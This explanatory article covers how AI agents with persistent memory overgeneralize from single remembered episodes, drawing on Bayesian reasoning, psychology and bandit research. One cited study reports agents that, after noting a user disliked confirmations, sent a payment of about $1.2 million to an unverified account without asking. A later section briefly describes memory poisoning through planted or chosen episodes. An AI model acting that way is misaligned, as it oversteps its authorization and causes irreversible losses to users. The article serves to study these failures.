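# Overgeneralization from single salient episodes in agents with persistent memory

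## What does it mean to overgeneralize from one remembered episode?

Many AI agents now keep records of earlier tasks and use them in later ones. Such an agent overgeneralizes from a single episode when one stored experience changes what it does in situations where that experience gives no evidence about what to do. The experience is often striking, such as a serious failure or a lucky success. The problem arises in reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error and train repeatedly on stored experience. It also arises in agents built on large language models, which store text about past tasks and reread it later.

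*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides a small, well-documented example. It consists of twenty text games whose hidden rules an agent has to discover over several playthroughs. In one of them, GemForge, the player fuses pairs of ingredients to make gems, then fuses those gems into more valuable ones, up to a third tier. A pair that is not a recipe uses up both inputs and leaves only slag. In one run, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 played the game using EvoTest, a method that revises the agent's guiding prompt between playthroughs. The agent had tried one fusion, jade with opal, and got slag. An early prompt recorded that result correctly, but the prompt for the fifth playthrough forbade all second-tier and third-tier fusions, including one that would have worked.

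The run scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 out of a possible 791. The ban does not explain the whole shortfall, because the score had levelled off by the third playthrough. The mistake is also not inevitable with EvoTest, since its best playthroughs of GemForge with a different model, Kimi K3, averaged 82% of the maximum. Li and colleagues add that the case does not establish why methods that condense experience into rules sometimes did worse than keeping the full history.

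The case is useful because the right conclusion is known. Outcomes in GemForge are deterministic, so one failure is enough to justify the rule "do not fuse jade with opal", but it is very weak evidence about other pairs. The game has five recipes for first-tier gems and four that turn those gems into second-tier ones. If the first five recipes yield five different gems, there are ten pairs of unlike gems to try, and four of them work. A player picking a pair at random would then fail on the first attempt six times in ten.

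### The terms

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions over several steps toward a goal and receives their results. An *episode* is one bounded run of experience, such as a task attempt, a conversation or, in reinforcement learning, the whole sequence of steps from a starting state to a final one. A *transition* is a single step from one state to the next. Agents that replay stored experience usually store it as transitions, so they may give too much weight to a single transition rather than a whole episode. *Persistent memory* is anything kept from earlier episodes that can affect later ones. It may hold the raw episode, which is the record of actions, observations and outcome, or a *lesson*, which is a rule, summary or reflection written from one or more episodes for reuse.

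*Salience* is whatever makes a memory system more likely to keep or use an episode, such as surprise, the size of the reward or loss, a high importance rating, or recency. *Scope* is the set of situations in which an episode or lesson is good evidence about what to do. An agent *overgeneralizes* when a stored episode changes its behaviour in situations outside the episode's scope.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) put the last two definitions in symbols. Let H be the history from which a memory m came. Then sc(H) is the set of situations in which the preference or procedure learned from H is warranted, and sc(m) is the set that the memory's wording covers. Suppose the agent acts on m in a situation x outside sc(H). If x is inside sc(m), the agent made the mistake when writing the memory, by wording it too broadly. If x is outside sc(m), the wording was narrow enough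 to exclude x, but the agent read the memory as applying more widely.

A note can produce the first kind of error by omitting a single condition. Suppose that acting without asking is right in context c₀ and harmful everywhere else. If the note leaves out c₀, it covers every context, and an agent that follows it literally does harm with probability P(x ≠ c₀), the share of later situations that differ from the original one. GemForge fits this pattern because sc(H) contains one pair of gems, while the wording of the final prompt covers two whole tiers. A raw transcript cannot introduce this error because it records only what happened, so any overgeneralization from it must occur when the agent reads it.

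This definition is awkward to apply because a memory's scope depends on how the world works, and outside a designed game there may be nobody who knows that. Experimenters avoid this problem by building tasks that are clearly outside the memory's scope. A deployed agent has to estimate the scope from the same limited evidence that produced the memory.

### Three kinds of memory

A *replay buffer* stores past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the state that followed. A training algorithm repeatedly draws batches from the buffer and uses them to adjust the weights of the agent's neural network. The agent does not look anything up in the buffer when it acts. An episode's influence is already in the weights by then, so deleting its record does not remove that influence.

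A *searched text store* does not change the model's weights. For each new task, a *retrieval* step searches the store for a few items, usually those most similar to the task, and adds them to the model's context. The number of items can be very small. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied an agent for querying hospital records that retrieves four past cases and a driving agent that retrieves only one, so the driving agent has a single stored episode as its precedent.

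A *profile* is a short text that is always in context, so the agent doesn't have to search for the episode when it starts a new task. ChatGPT's saved memories are one example. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* recommends them for anything the user wants ChatGPT to keep in mind at all times. EvoTest's guiding prompt is another example, used inside a game. Products mix these designs, and ChatGPT can also draw on past chats that the user never asked it to save.

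### Five points at which one episode can gain weight

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey, uses two equations to describe memory as a loop. In simplified notation, the agent's action is a = π(x, R(M, x), g), where x is the current input, g is the goal, M is the memory and R is the operation that reads from it. The memory then becomes M′ = U(M, x, a, o, r), where o is feedback from the environment, r is any reward and U is the operation that writes to the memory and tidies it. One episode can gain too much weight at five points in this loop.

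A remembered episode can stand out simply because it was stored. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT originally saved memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an explicit instruction to remember something. A memory store built this way keeps the exceptions and misses the uneventful days around them, so it is a poor guide to how often anything happens.

The episode must then be *selected* for retrieval, usually based on similarity, recency and rated importance. Some designs deliberately add emotional weight. *PsychoAgent* (2026) describes an agent, modeled on human memory, that first shortlists emotionally charged memories by meaning and then re-ranks them by salience. Similarly, some algorithms that use replay buffers draw a transition more often when its outcome was further from the prediction.

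The third point is *being turned into a rule*, as in GemForge. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives another example, from the simulated science tasks of ScienceWorld. One stored lesson was that a lighter, fire source or oven may be necessary in tasks about changing the state of a substance, but many such tasks require cooling or freezing. The hedge "may be" helps little, because the lesson still directs the agent toward heat in every state-change task.

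An agent can misapply even a sound memory. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how far stored memories sway an assistant's judgement, includes a user who generally prefers a model called Atlas because it is familiar and quick to configure. When asked about summarizing finance reports, the agent acknowledged that a rival model, Boreal, had better numbers but still recommended Atlas. Measuring this kind of effect requires a control, because any extra text in the context may shift a model's output. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares an agent's tool settings under memories that reflect a trait, such as cost-consciousness, with its settings under neutral memories and under no memories. It counts an effect only when the trait memories worsen the settings significantly more than the neutral memories do.

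The last point is *shaping the experience stored next*. Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembles an old one, agents tend to repeat what the retrieved record did, including its errors. If the agent then stores the result, the error is in two records. The hospital-records agent, running on the small model GPT-4o-mini, answered 13.0% of questions correctly when it stored every attempt, against 16.9% when it kept only its 100 initial examples. In GemForge, the error persists instead because an agent that obeys a ban on fusion never performs the fusion that would refute it.

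Not every system has all five points. A profile has no selection step. A replay buffer has no step where anyone writes a rule in words, though the network trained on it still generalizes.

### Four problems that look similar

A single failure sometimes warrants a change of course, just as one burn is enough to learn about stoves. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested a case near the boundary between justified learning and overgeneralization. Each of 256 synthetic worlds offered two interchangeable tools with long track records, one succeeding in 80–93% of runs and the other in 50–70%. The better tool then failed once. A language model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model, with the full log in view, chose a tool for the next run. It picked the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when the lesson was in memory and in 0.4% when an irrelevant note took its place.

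Whether switching tools after a recent failure is an error depends on what the log included about failures. In half the worlds, it included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, so switching was a mistake. In the other half, it lacked that statement, and a recent failure could reasonably be a sign that the tool was currently broken. The measured effect was about 4 percentage points in the first half and 18 in the second, so most of it occurred where switching is at least defensible. The effect also varied considerably between models. For five of the eleven, the analysis could rule out an overall effect as large as 10 points.

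Overgeneralizing from a memory differs from relying on a stale one, which was correct when the system stored it but no longer is. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to remember a trip to Singapore in July. If the assistant suggests restaurants there in September, it is relying on a stale memory. If it instead recommends a Singapore tax adviser in September, the memory is still stale, but the bigger problem is that a holiday was never evidence of residence. The test is whether the inference would have been sound on the day the memory was stored. Updating the memory fixes staleness but not overgeneralization.

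In **catastrophic forgetting**, a neural network loses older skills because training on new material overwrites the weights behind them. Overgeneralization can produce the same symptom. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) added a single written lesson to an agent's prompt and compared it with the original agent. Broad, underspecified lessons did more damage than specific ones, both on tasks from the agent's archive and on boundary cases, which resemble the source episode but to which the lesson does not apply. The agent would seem to have lost old skills, but removing the lesson from the prompt restores the original agent. The two failures are harder to distinguish in a replay-trained agent, because repeated training on one crash may both teach avoidance and overwrite a skill. The word "forgetting" does not show which failure occurred, since *PATH-Bench* (2026) applies it to language-model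 agents whose performance depends on the order in which they accumulated experience.

**Planted memories.** An attacker may insert false records or instructions into an agent's memory. Liang and colleagues stress that the failures they study occur without an attacker. Every interaction is benign and the agent writes the memory itself, so there is no malicious content to filter. The hard case is an attack that uses only true experiences. Nakayashiki cites earlier work in which an adversary arranges episodes that are correct in their own setting, and the agent consolidates them into rules that are too general. The agent makes the ordinary mistake of overgeneralizing, but from episodes the adversary chose to cause it.

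### Salience and overreach are separate variables

There is good reason to think that vivid memories are the ones people overgeneralize from. *CogBias* (2026) summarizes the psychological literature on the availability bias, in which people give too much weight to dramatic, recent or emotionally vivid events. Studies of artificial agents need to measure salience and overgeneralization separately, because either can occur without the other.

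Liang and colleagues give the clearest example of an agent overgeneralizing from an unremarkable memory. A user asked an agent to delete some benchmark results, the agent asked for confirmation, and the user told it to go ahead without checking. The agent recorded this as "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a later session with that note loaded, the agent sent a payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account in all ten trials. Without the note, it stopped to ask every time. A model acting as judge rated the stakes of the original chores at a median of 2 on a ten-point scale and those of the later tasks at 9. Across 200 such tasks, the model in this example, Claude Sonnet 4.6, took the unsafe action about 80% of the time with a note and less than 1% without. Claude Fable 5 did so only about 5% of the time with a note.

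But an agent can also learn roughly the right amount from a conspicuous failure. In Haunted Inn, another game that Li and colleagues built, the player assigns guests to rooms under hidden taboos. One agent placed guests greedily and had no safe room left for the last of them. It noted that it needed to hold rooms in reserve and changed its plan for the next playthrough. The score rose from 100 to 115, though the guest list had also changed, so the rise doesn't measure how much the lesson helped.

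Deleting a scratch file is unremarkable, so the rates in *The Memory Trap* measure overgeneralization from stored preferences in general. They don't estimate how much further an agent would generalize from a memory of something dramatic.

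## How much should a single episode change what an agent does?

Judging whether an agent learned too much from an episode requires a standard for how much it should have learned. Bayes' rule provides one. It calculates what the agent should believe after the episode by combining its earlier beliefs, called the prior, with how probable the episode would be under each hypothesis.

### What one failure is evidence for

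In a simplified version of the fusion game, the agent gives a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that all fusions of a certain kind fail, and 0.9 to the hypothesis that each one has an independent 0.5 chance of working. Before trying any, it should expect a given fusion to fail with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

Then the first fusion fails. Failure was certain under the first hypothesis and had a 50% chance under the second, so the odds on the first hypothesis double, from 1:9 to 2:9. Its probability rises from 0.1 to about 0.18, which raises the chance that an untried fusion fails from 0.55 to 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.59. An agent that adopts a blanket ban like the one in GemForge acts as if that chance were 1.

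Each further failure doubles the odds. After five failures in a row, the odds are 32:9, so the first hypothesis has a probability of 0.78 and the next untried fusion has a 0.89 chance of failing. A single success at any point would refute the first hypothesis.

The severity of the failure affects this calculation only if a failure is more likely to be that severe under one hypothesis than under the other. Otherwise, a fusion that blew up the workshop would also double the odds. The prior matters far more. If the agent had started at 0.5 instead of 0.1, one failure would have raised the first hypothesis to 0.67 and the chance of another failure to 0.83. People learn so much about stoves from one burn because they already have good reason to think that hot stoves behave alike. Two observers with different priors can therefore disagree about whether an agent overgeneralized, even if both do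 the arithmetic correctly.

### Stakes and the value of trying again

The agent's decision should depend on the possible gain and loss as well as on the forecast. When the forecast probability of failure is 0.59, a single try with no later benefit is worth making only if the gain from success exceeds about 1.4 times the loss from failure. Before the first failure the threshold was 1.2, and after five failures it is about 8.

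An agent can also learn from a single episode how much it loses when an action fails. Suppose it expected the loss from a failed fusion to be half of what a success would earn, and the first failure shows that the loss is fifty times what a success would earn. The agent should now stop, even though its estimate of how often fusions fail has hardly changed. It can therefore be rational for an agent to strongly avoid an action after one disaster without believing that the action always fails.

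Lowering the stakes would show whether an agent avoids fusion because a failure wastes ingredients and does damage, or because it believes fusion never works. If the ingredients are free and a failure does no damage, only the first kind of agent has a reason to try again. A stored lesson that reads "never fuse" loses this distinction, because it records neither what a failure would lose nor the estimated chance of one.

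The threshold of 1.4 also leaves out the value of what the agent would learn from another try. If a failure loses 1 and a success gains 1.3, one more try after the first failure loses 0.06 on average. But if it succeeds, the agent knows that fusions of this kind can work, and each remaining untried fusion is then worth 0.15 on average. With five others left, the try is worth about −0.06 + 0.41 × 5 × 0.15 = 0.25, even if the agent plans to give up after another failure. The calculation changes if a failure would end the agent's run, because the agent could not then use what it learned.

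### How far the update should spread

So far, we have assumed that every fusion of a kind is equally informative about every other. But real situations resemble each other to different degrees, and an episode should count for less as the resemblance weakens. The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that generalization falls off roughly exponentially with distance, where distance is how different two things seem to the learner. He derived this from the learner's uncertainty. A learner who sees that one item has some consequence can assume that it belongs to a region of items that share the consequence, but doesn't know where the region's edges lie.

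Suppose that items lie along a line and an agent fails on one of them. The region of failure is equally likely to be 1, 2, 4 or 8 units long, and equally likely to be in any position that includes the failed item. The probability that a new item falls inside the region is then 0.53 at a distance of 1 unit, 0.31 at 2 units and 0.13 at 4 units. Psychologists call such a curve a *generalization gradient*. A rule written in words tends to replace the gradient with a step, because it applies at full strength to everything it names.

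The distance also has to reflect what causes the outcome, and two cases can look strikingly alike without sharing that cause. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) imagine a clinician whose patient complains of being tired of life. The clinician remembers one earlier patient who attempted suicide and judges the risk by how similar the two patients are. The similarity may be real, but only a minority of depressed patients attempt suicide, and the clinician can't learn that from one memorable case.

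Agents also have good reasons to rely heavily on single episodes. In 2007 the neuroscientists Máté Lengyel and Peter Dayan studied *episodic control*, in which an agent stores a sequence of actions that turned out well and repeats it on returning to the same state. In their simulations, this worked better early in learning than planning with a learned model of the environment, because a model built from very little data contains errors that compound over a plan of several steps. The advantage faded as the agent gained experience. These results support repeating what worked in the same state, but they give little support for applying the lesson of one episode to different states.

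### What people do with striking outcomes

Tversky and Kahneman studied the *availability heuristic*, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It usually works, because common things are easier to recall. Their experiments tested cases where ease of recall did not match frequency. In one, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but it is easier to think of words by their first letter. For most of the letters, 105 people chose first place.

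Another experiment is more closely related to salience. People heard a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Those asked to recall the list remembered an average of 12.3 famous names and 8.4 less famous ones. Of the 99 people who instead judged which sex had more names, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the famous names.

The group with the famous names was slightly smaller than the other, so fame probably caused people to misjudge which was larger. But no decision depended on their judgment of the list. Tversky and Kahneman did not measure the effect of a single event. They offer only the everyday observation that an accident seems more likely for a while after one passes an overturned car.

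Later experiments added choices and rewards. In *Extreme Outcomes Sway Risky Decisions from Experience* (Ludvig, Madan and Spetch, 2013), people chose repeatedly between pictures of doors and learned from the results what each door paid. One door always gave 20 points, while another gave 40 or nothing with equal chance. A second pair of doors took away the same amounts. People chose the risky door more often for gains than for losses. They usually do the reverse when told the odds, a contrast Ludvig and Spetch (2011) had already investigated in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*.

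The proposed explanation is that people give extra weight to the best and worst outcomes in a session. The gain of 40 would then make one gamble look better than it is, and the loss of 40 would make the other look worse. Madan, Ludvig and Spetch (2013), in *Remembering the best and worst of times*, tested whether memory was responsible. In one version with no losses, people chose between a sure 60 and an even chance of 40 or 80 on some trials, and between a sure 20 and an even chance of 0 or 40 on others. They took the first gamble 55% of the time and the second 14%.

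Afterwards, participants named the first outcome each door brought to mind and estimated how often each outcome had occurred. They tended to name the extreme outcome first and to overestimate its frequency, although the other outcome of the same gamble was just as common. Those who named the extreme loss first gambled less on losses.

Madan, Ludvig and Spetch (2018), in *Comparative inspiration*, review 15 experiments of this type with more than 1,300 people. People were mostly cautious, strongly avoiding the gamble in the worse pair but close to indifferent in the better one. In one experiment, a picture associated with an earlier win, shown just before a choice, made people more likely to gamble, which suggests that what comes to mind affects the choice. *People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays* reports a preregistered experiment with 277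 participants in which this overweighting of extreme outcomes persisted with delays of up to seven days between learning and choosing.

These results support the idea that salience changes how much a memory counts, but they are a poor guide to the effect of one episode because participants saw each extreme outcome many times, over hundreds of trials. The sure and risky doors paid the same on average, so choosing either was a preference rather than a mistake, and only the frequency estimates were wrong. The effect also requires the better and worse pairs to appear in the same session. Madan and colleagues report that Konstantinidis, Taylor and Newell found it was largest for small payoffs and diminished when payoffs reached the thousands.

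Researchers also disagree about what makes an outcome extreme. In one of the reviewed experiments, people gave extra weight to outcomes that were merely close to the best or worst. In *What is an extreme outcome in risky choice?*, Holwerda and Newell compared two views. One is that only the best and worst outcomes get extra weight, and the other is that an outcome's influence grows with its distance from the middle. They found some support for the second view, but neither fully explained people's choices.

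When people learn from experience, they usually give rare outcomes too little weight. Offered a sure $5 or a 5% chance of $100, they tend to gamble if they read the odds and to take the sure money if they learned the odds by trial. Extreme outcomes tend to get too much weight, so the two tendencies conflict for a one-off disaster, which is both rare and extreme. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues point out in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* that earlier work on learning from experience had studied rarity and extremity only separately.

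Language models don't necessarily share these habits. *CogBias* includes a family of tests labelled "information processing and salience", and the choices of three models depended on presentation order in 30%, 56% and 66% of cases. But an option's position in a list is different from how vivid or harmful an episode was, so those figures don't measure availability.

### Can it be rational to oversample extreme events?

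In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) argue that giving extreme events extra weight can be rational. They reason that nobody has time to consider every possible outcome of an action, so a decision-maker recalls or imagines a few and estimates the action's value from those. Averaging outcomes sampled at their real frequencies gives an unbiased estimate, but a small sample will usually miss a rare catastrophe.

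Their example is Russian roulette, with a reward of 1 for surviving and a loss of a billion for dying. Someone who samples outcomes at their true probabilities needs 51 samples to refuse the game at least 99.99% of the time. If they instead sample each outcome in proportion to its probability times the size of its utility, q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o)|, death comes up more than 99.99% of the time and one sample is enough. The resulting estimate exaggerates the danger about sixfold but still leads to the right decision.

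The full method corrects for sampling extreme outcomes too often by giving each of them less weight in the average, in inverse proportion to its size. Suppose an action earns 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 50 with probability 0.01. Its average value is 0.49, so it is worth taking. The method samples the loss 34% of the time, so the average of a large sample is about −16 without the correction and the correct 0.49 with it. An agent whose memory preferentially retrieves striking episodes, and which doesn't correct for this, would reject a good action even if it drew more samples.

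With only one sample, the correction has no effect, because a weighted average of one number is that number. The decision-maker would then refuse this worthwhile action a third of the time, compared with 1% under ordinary sampling. Oversampling helps when the rare outcome dominates the average, as in roulette, but can do harm otherwise.

The mathematical argument for the method is also weakest when samples are small. Lieder and colleagues choose the sampling rule that minimizes the variance of the estimate, because bias shrinks faster than variance as the sample grows. But when they fitted their models to the door experiments, the best fits used only one to four samples per decision.

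Their own evidence on frequency has a similar weakness. After exclusions, 78 people estimated how many American adults had gone through each of 37 events in 2015, from headaches to murder. The more extreme people considered an event, the more they overestimated its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46. They overestimated the frequency of suicide by 927% and of divorce by 27%. But the more extreme events were also rarer, and people may overestimate rare events for other reasons. The door experiments are better evidence because the competing outcomes were equally common.

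It is unclear whether computation is scarce enough to justify the bias. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of how much computation it takes a person to imagine an outcome. If it takes little, people should sample more outcomes and show less bias. They predict that time pressure will widen the gap between choices about gains and choices about losses. Madan, Spetch and Ludvig had already tested time pressure in the door task. People gambled more, but the increase was the same for high and low payoffs, and the extra weight on extremes did not change. This counts against the prediction, although hurrying people may not have reduced the number of outcomes they recalled.

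How many past episodes an artificial agent can draw on depends on its design. The driving agent that retrieves one past case is severely limited. But the models in Nakayashiki's experiment could see the full log and count the failures, so a shortage of samples cannot justify giving the latest one extra weight.

The argument also assumes that the decision-maker knows how often each outcome occurs, or has enough experience for memory to reflect it. The roulette player knows that one chamber in six holds a bullet, but an agent with a single crash on record doesn't know its risk of crashing. One crash in twenty trips is about as likely if the risk per trip is 1% as if it is 15% (the probabilities are 17% and 14%). Recalling the crash more often ensures that the agent considers it, but doesn't help it determine which of those risks it faces or whether other roads are equally risky.

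## Why do bad first experiences often go uncorrected?

An agent that avoids a route after one crash can't learn how risky the route is by driving it again. This is an example of the *hot stove effect*, which Denrell and March described in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. When an agent rates an option too low, it stops choosing that option and so stops collecting the evidence that would correct the rating. Ratings that are too high are soon corrected, because the agent keeps choosing the option and seeing the results.

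Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between a safe option that always gives a reward of 0 and a risky one whose rewards are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The agent tries the risky option once, and from then on picks whichever option has the higher average so far. About 31% of such agents get a negative first reward. Their average estimate of the risky option's value is −0.64, and they never revise it because they never try that option again. The other 69% start with an average estimate of 1.01, which is too high, but they keep choosing the risky option, so their estimates fall towards 0.5. Some of these agents later get rewards low enough to pull their average below 0, and they quit too. In total, about 47% of agents abandon the better option.

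These agents appear risk-averse, although they only compare averages. If the standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, with the same mean, 40% of them would get a negative first payoff. Denrell and March argue that the effect biases both individuals and organizations against risky and novel options, a bias that people usually attribute to traits such as an aversion to uncertainty.

The first payoff in this example is real evidence about the option, so avoiding the option for a while is not overgeneralization. The hot stove effect matters here because it keeps overgeneralizations from being corrected. Twain's cat wrongly avoided cold stoves, so it never learned that they were safe. The effect occurs only when avoiding an option cuts off information about it. An agent that can see what payoff the avoided option would have given, or how other agents fare with it, can correct its mistake without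 trying the option again.

### The price of trying again

One remedy is to explore at random. An *ε-greedy* agent picks an option at random in a fixed share of rounds, say 10%, and otherwise picks the best one so far. With two options, it tries the one it has been avoiding in 5% of rounds, so a bad first payoff keeps it away for about 20 rounds on average. Because it never stops exploring, it still takes the safe option in 5% of rounds after it learns that the risky one is better, and so loses an average of 0.025 per round. Agents that never explore eventually lose much more, about 0.24 per round, averaged over those that quit the risky option and those that don't.

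Another remedy is to add a bonus for uncertainty. The Upper Confidence Bound algorithm, or UCB, chooses the option with the highest value of

Q(a) + C × √(ln t / N(a)),

where Q(a) is the average payoff of option a so far, N(a) is how often the agent has tried it, t is the number of rounds and C is a constant. The bonus grows while the agent stays away, so it always returns eventually.

How soon an agent returns to an option depends heavily on how bad the first payoff was. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets C to 0.5. With that value, and no bonus for the safe option because its payoff is known, an agent whose first payoff was −0.64 tries again in round 6, while one whose first payoff was −1.5 waits more than 8,000 rounds. A single severe result can therefore effectively defeat a method designed to prevent permanent avoidance.

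Doubling C to 1 would bring the second agent back in round 10, but it would also make agents spend more rounds on options that really are bad. If the risky option's true mean were −0.5, an agent with C = 1 would try it about 28 times in the first thousand rounds, compared with about 7 times for C = 0.5.

An agent can also wait before judging. If agents draw four times before comparing averages, the share that start with a negative estimate falls from 31% to 16%. Denrell and March also find that the bias shrinks when agents adapt more slowly, less precisely or with less reliable recall, but that each of these changes makes an agent more likely to persist with a truly poor option.

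### Avoidance does not have to be complete

In the example above, agents that quit never came back. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that a bias remains even when a low estimate only makes an agent sample an option less often. For instance, a firm may prefer graduates of one university but still hire a few from another when it can't fill its positions.

In the model's first period, a learner draws k payoffs and averages them. In the second, it draws n more, where n depends on that first average. Its final estimate is the average of all k + n payoffs. In Denrell's example, payoffs are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner starts with two draws, then takes ten more if their average is positive and one more if it is negative. The final estimate averages −0.141 and is negative about 59% of the time.

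This happens because later draws dilute a good start more than a bad one. A first average of +1 shrinks, in expectation, to 2/12, or about 0.17, because ten new payoffs with mean 0 join the two old ones. A first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. In general, if u is the true mean and x̄₁ the first average, the expected final estimate is

u + k × Cov(x̄₁, 1/(k + n)).

If the learner draws more after a good start, n rises with x̄₁ and 1/(k + n) falls, so the covariance is negative and the estimate is too low on average. If it draws more after a bad start, the estimate is too high on average. An agent that investigated its failures more thoroughly than its successes would therefore end up too optimistic.

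The general result assumes that all draws are independent and come from the same distribution, that the learner always draws at least once more, and that n strictly increases with the first average. It doesn't require normally distributed payoffs. Denrell also proves that most learners end up underestimating the true mean when the payoff distribution is symmetric with a single peak. A learner that gives recent payoffs more weight shows a similar bias, provided its starting belief is unbiased. In every version, the bias fades as the learner's total number of samples grows, so it matters most for agents with little experience.

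A Bayesian learner, unlike one who simply averages payoffs, accounts for how many payoffs an estimate is based on. Denrell therefore considers a population of Bayesian learners who face options of differing quality and correctly know how that quality is distributed. The average of their final beliefs equals the prior mean, so there is no bias overall. But if the prior and the payoffs are both normal, and higher estimates lead to more draws, more than half of the learners finish below the prior mean. With a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1, and the same rule of two draws followed by ten or one, 53.4% finish below it when the payoff variance is 1 and 57.7% when it is 5. The learners who finish above the prior mean have more data, so their beliefs move further from it, which offsets the larger number who finish below.

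This is the sense in which Denrell writes that most Bayesian learners "underestimate" an option. A learner whose estimate is below the prior mean may well be right, because its option may be poor, and no individual learner has made a mistake by the Bayesian standard. But someone who polled a thousand such agents and took the majority view would conclude that their options were worse than average.

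### What language models do in repeated choices

Language-model agents often settle on an option too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li et al., 2026), a model delegated arithmetic questions to one of two peers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. Before each of the 50 rounds, the model saw how often it had used each peer and how well that peer had done. In 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to pick one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it, and in many runs they picked the worse one. The bandit algorithm UCB usually explored first and then settled on the better peer.

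An early failure with the better peer would produce this result through the hot stove effect, but an early success with the worse peer could too, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The mistake was also small, losing about five correct answers over 50 rounds. In larger tests with several agents, Choi and colleagues found that telling models to balance exploring and exploiting often worked worse than picking peers at random. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) is more favourable to instructions, since it finds that early commitment to worse options is common among models not explicitly told to explore.

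Training can make the problem worse while improving the average score. Chen and colleagues trained versions of two small Qwen models to choose among five options, some by imitating UCB's calculations and others by reinforcement learning. The trained models did about as well as UCB on average, but they were more likely than the untrained ones to stop exploring too early and fail catastrophically. Some models rewarded for matching UCB's choices even outperformed it by using variants of it that could drop an option after a few poor results, so a developer who looked only at average reward would prefer them.

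Other experiments suggest that a bad outcome can lose its influence quickly. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and human participants 100 choices between two options. In one task, the safe option paid 0 and the risky one paid 1 with probability 0.9 and lost 10 otherwise, so the risky option was slightly worse on average. The models still chose it 74–90% of the time, and people chose it 71% of the time. Right after a loss of 10, the models mostly switched to the safe option, but this reaction had almost disappeared by the second trial after the loss.

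Across four such tasks, 78–91% of the models' choices matched a simple strategy of picking whichever option had paid more in the previous trial, compared with 67% of people's choices. People, but none of the models, showed "surprise triggers change", in which a rare outcome makes switching more likely even when it supports the choice just made. After choosing the safe option and seeing that the risky one would have lost 10, people switched to the risky one 58% of the time, compared with 48% when it would have gained 1.

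The experiment removed the cause of the hot stove effect by showing participants both options' payoffs after every trial, so these results don't show that the models are immune to it. If a model switched to the safe option after a loss, the next trial would usually show a payoff of 1 for the risky option, and the model would switch back. Without that information, a model that chose the option with the better latest payoff would never return to the risky one, because its latest payoff would remain a loss of 10, against a steady 0 for the safe option.

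An older study, *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024), found that Claude v1.3 reacted much more to successes than to failures. Claude played slot machines that paid $0.50 or nothing, and the study fitted its choices with a standard learning model, V ← V + α(r − V), where V is the expected payoff, r the actual payoff and α the learning rate. The fitted α was 0.87 when a machine paid more than expected and 0.10 when it paid less. Starting from an expectation of $0.25, one win would raise V to about $0.47, while one loss would lower it only to about $0.23. An agent like this is more likely to be misled by a lucky success than by an unlucky failure.

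Claude v1.3 learned more from good results than from bad ones about the machine it chose. When it also saw what the other machine would have paid, it learned more about that machine from bad results, so in both cases it favoured evidence that it had chosen well. When the prompt described someone else playing, it learned equally from good and bad results. Schubert and colleagues found the same patterns in small networks trained specifically for these tasks, which suggests that the asymmetry is a good strategy in such tasks. However, they inferred the learning rates from choices, and Claude v1.3 is several generations old.

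Small models may even repeat the exact action that just failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six models on tool use and found that keeping a failed call and its error message in the transcript made all six more likely to write the same call again. The models' most likely output was an exact copy of the call on 19% of items after the failure, compared with none before it. Most of the effect came from the call's presence in the transcript, whatever the error message said. Repeating a failed call doesn't correct an underestimate either, because it gives the agent no information about the alternatives.

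### Long records of defection

The effects of a bad experience may also last longer when an agent can see more of its past. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in four games where a player can gain by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, and the number of past rounds they could see varied from none to 80. Cooperation declined as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

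The size of the decline varied widely. In the Trust Game, where two players earn 10 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 92.7% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 7.3% when it saw 80. Mistral-7B's rate in the same game fell only from 37.8% to 34.8%, which also counts as one of the 18 declines. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 90% or more for every history of at least two rounds.

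Gemma-3-12B's written reasoning in the Trust Game resembles the hot stove effect. The model proposed cooperating to break a run of defections when it could see two past rounds, but when it could see 80, it concluded that the other player always defected and that it had no reason to change. A player that keeps defecting never finds out how its partner would respond to cooperation. Denrell cites earlier work that uses the same mechanism to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are.

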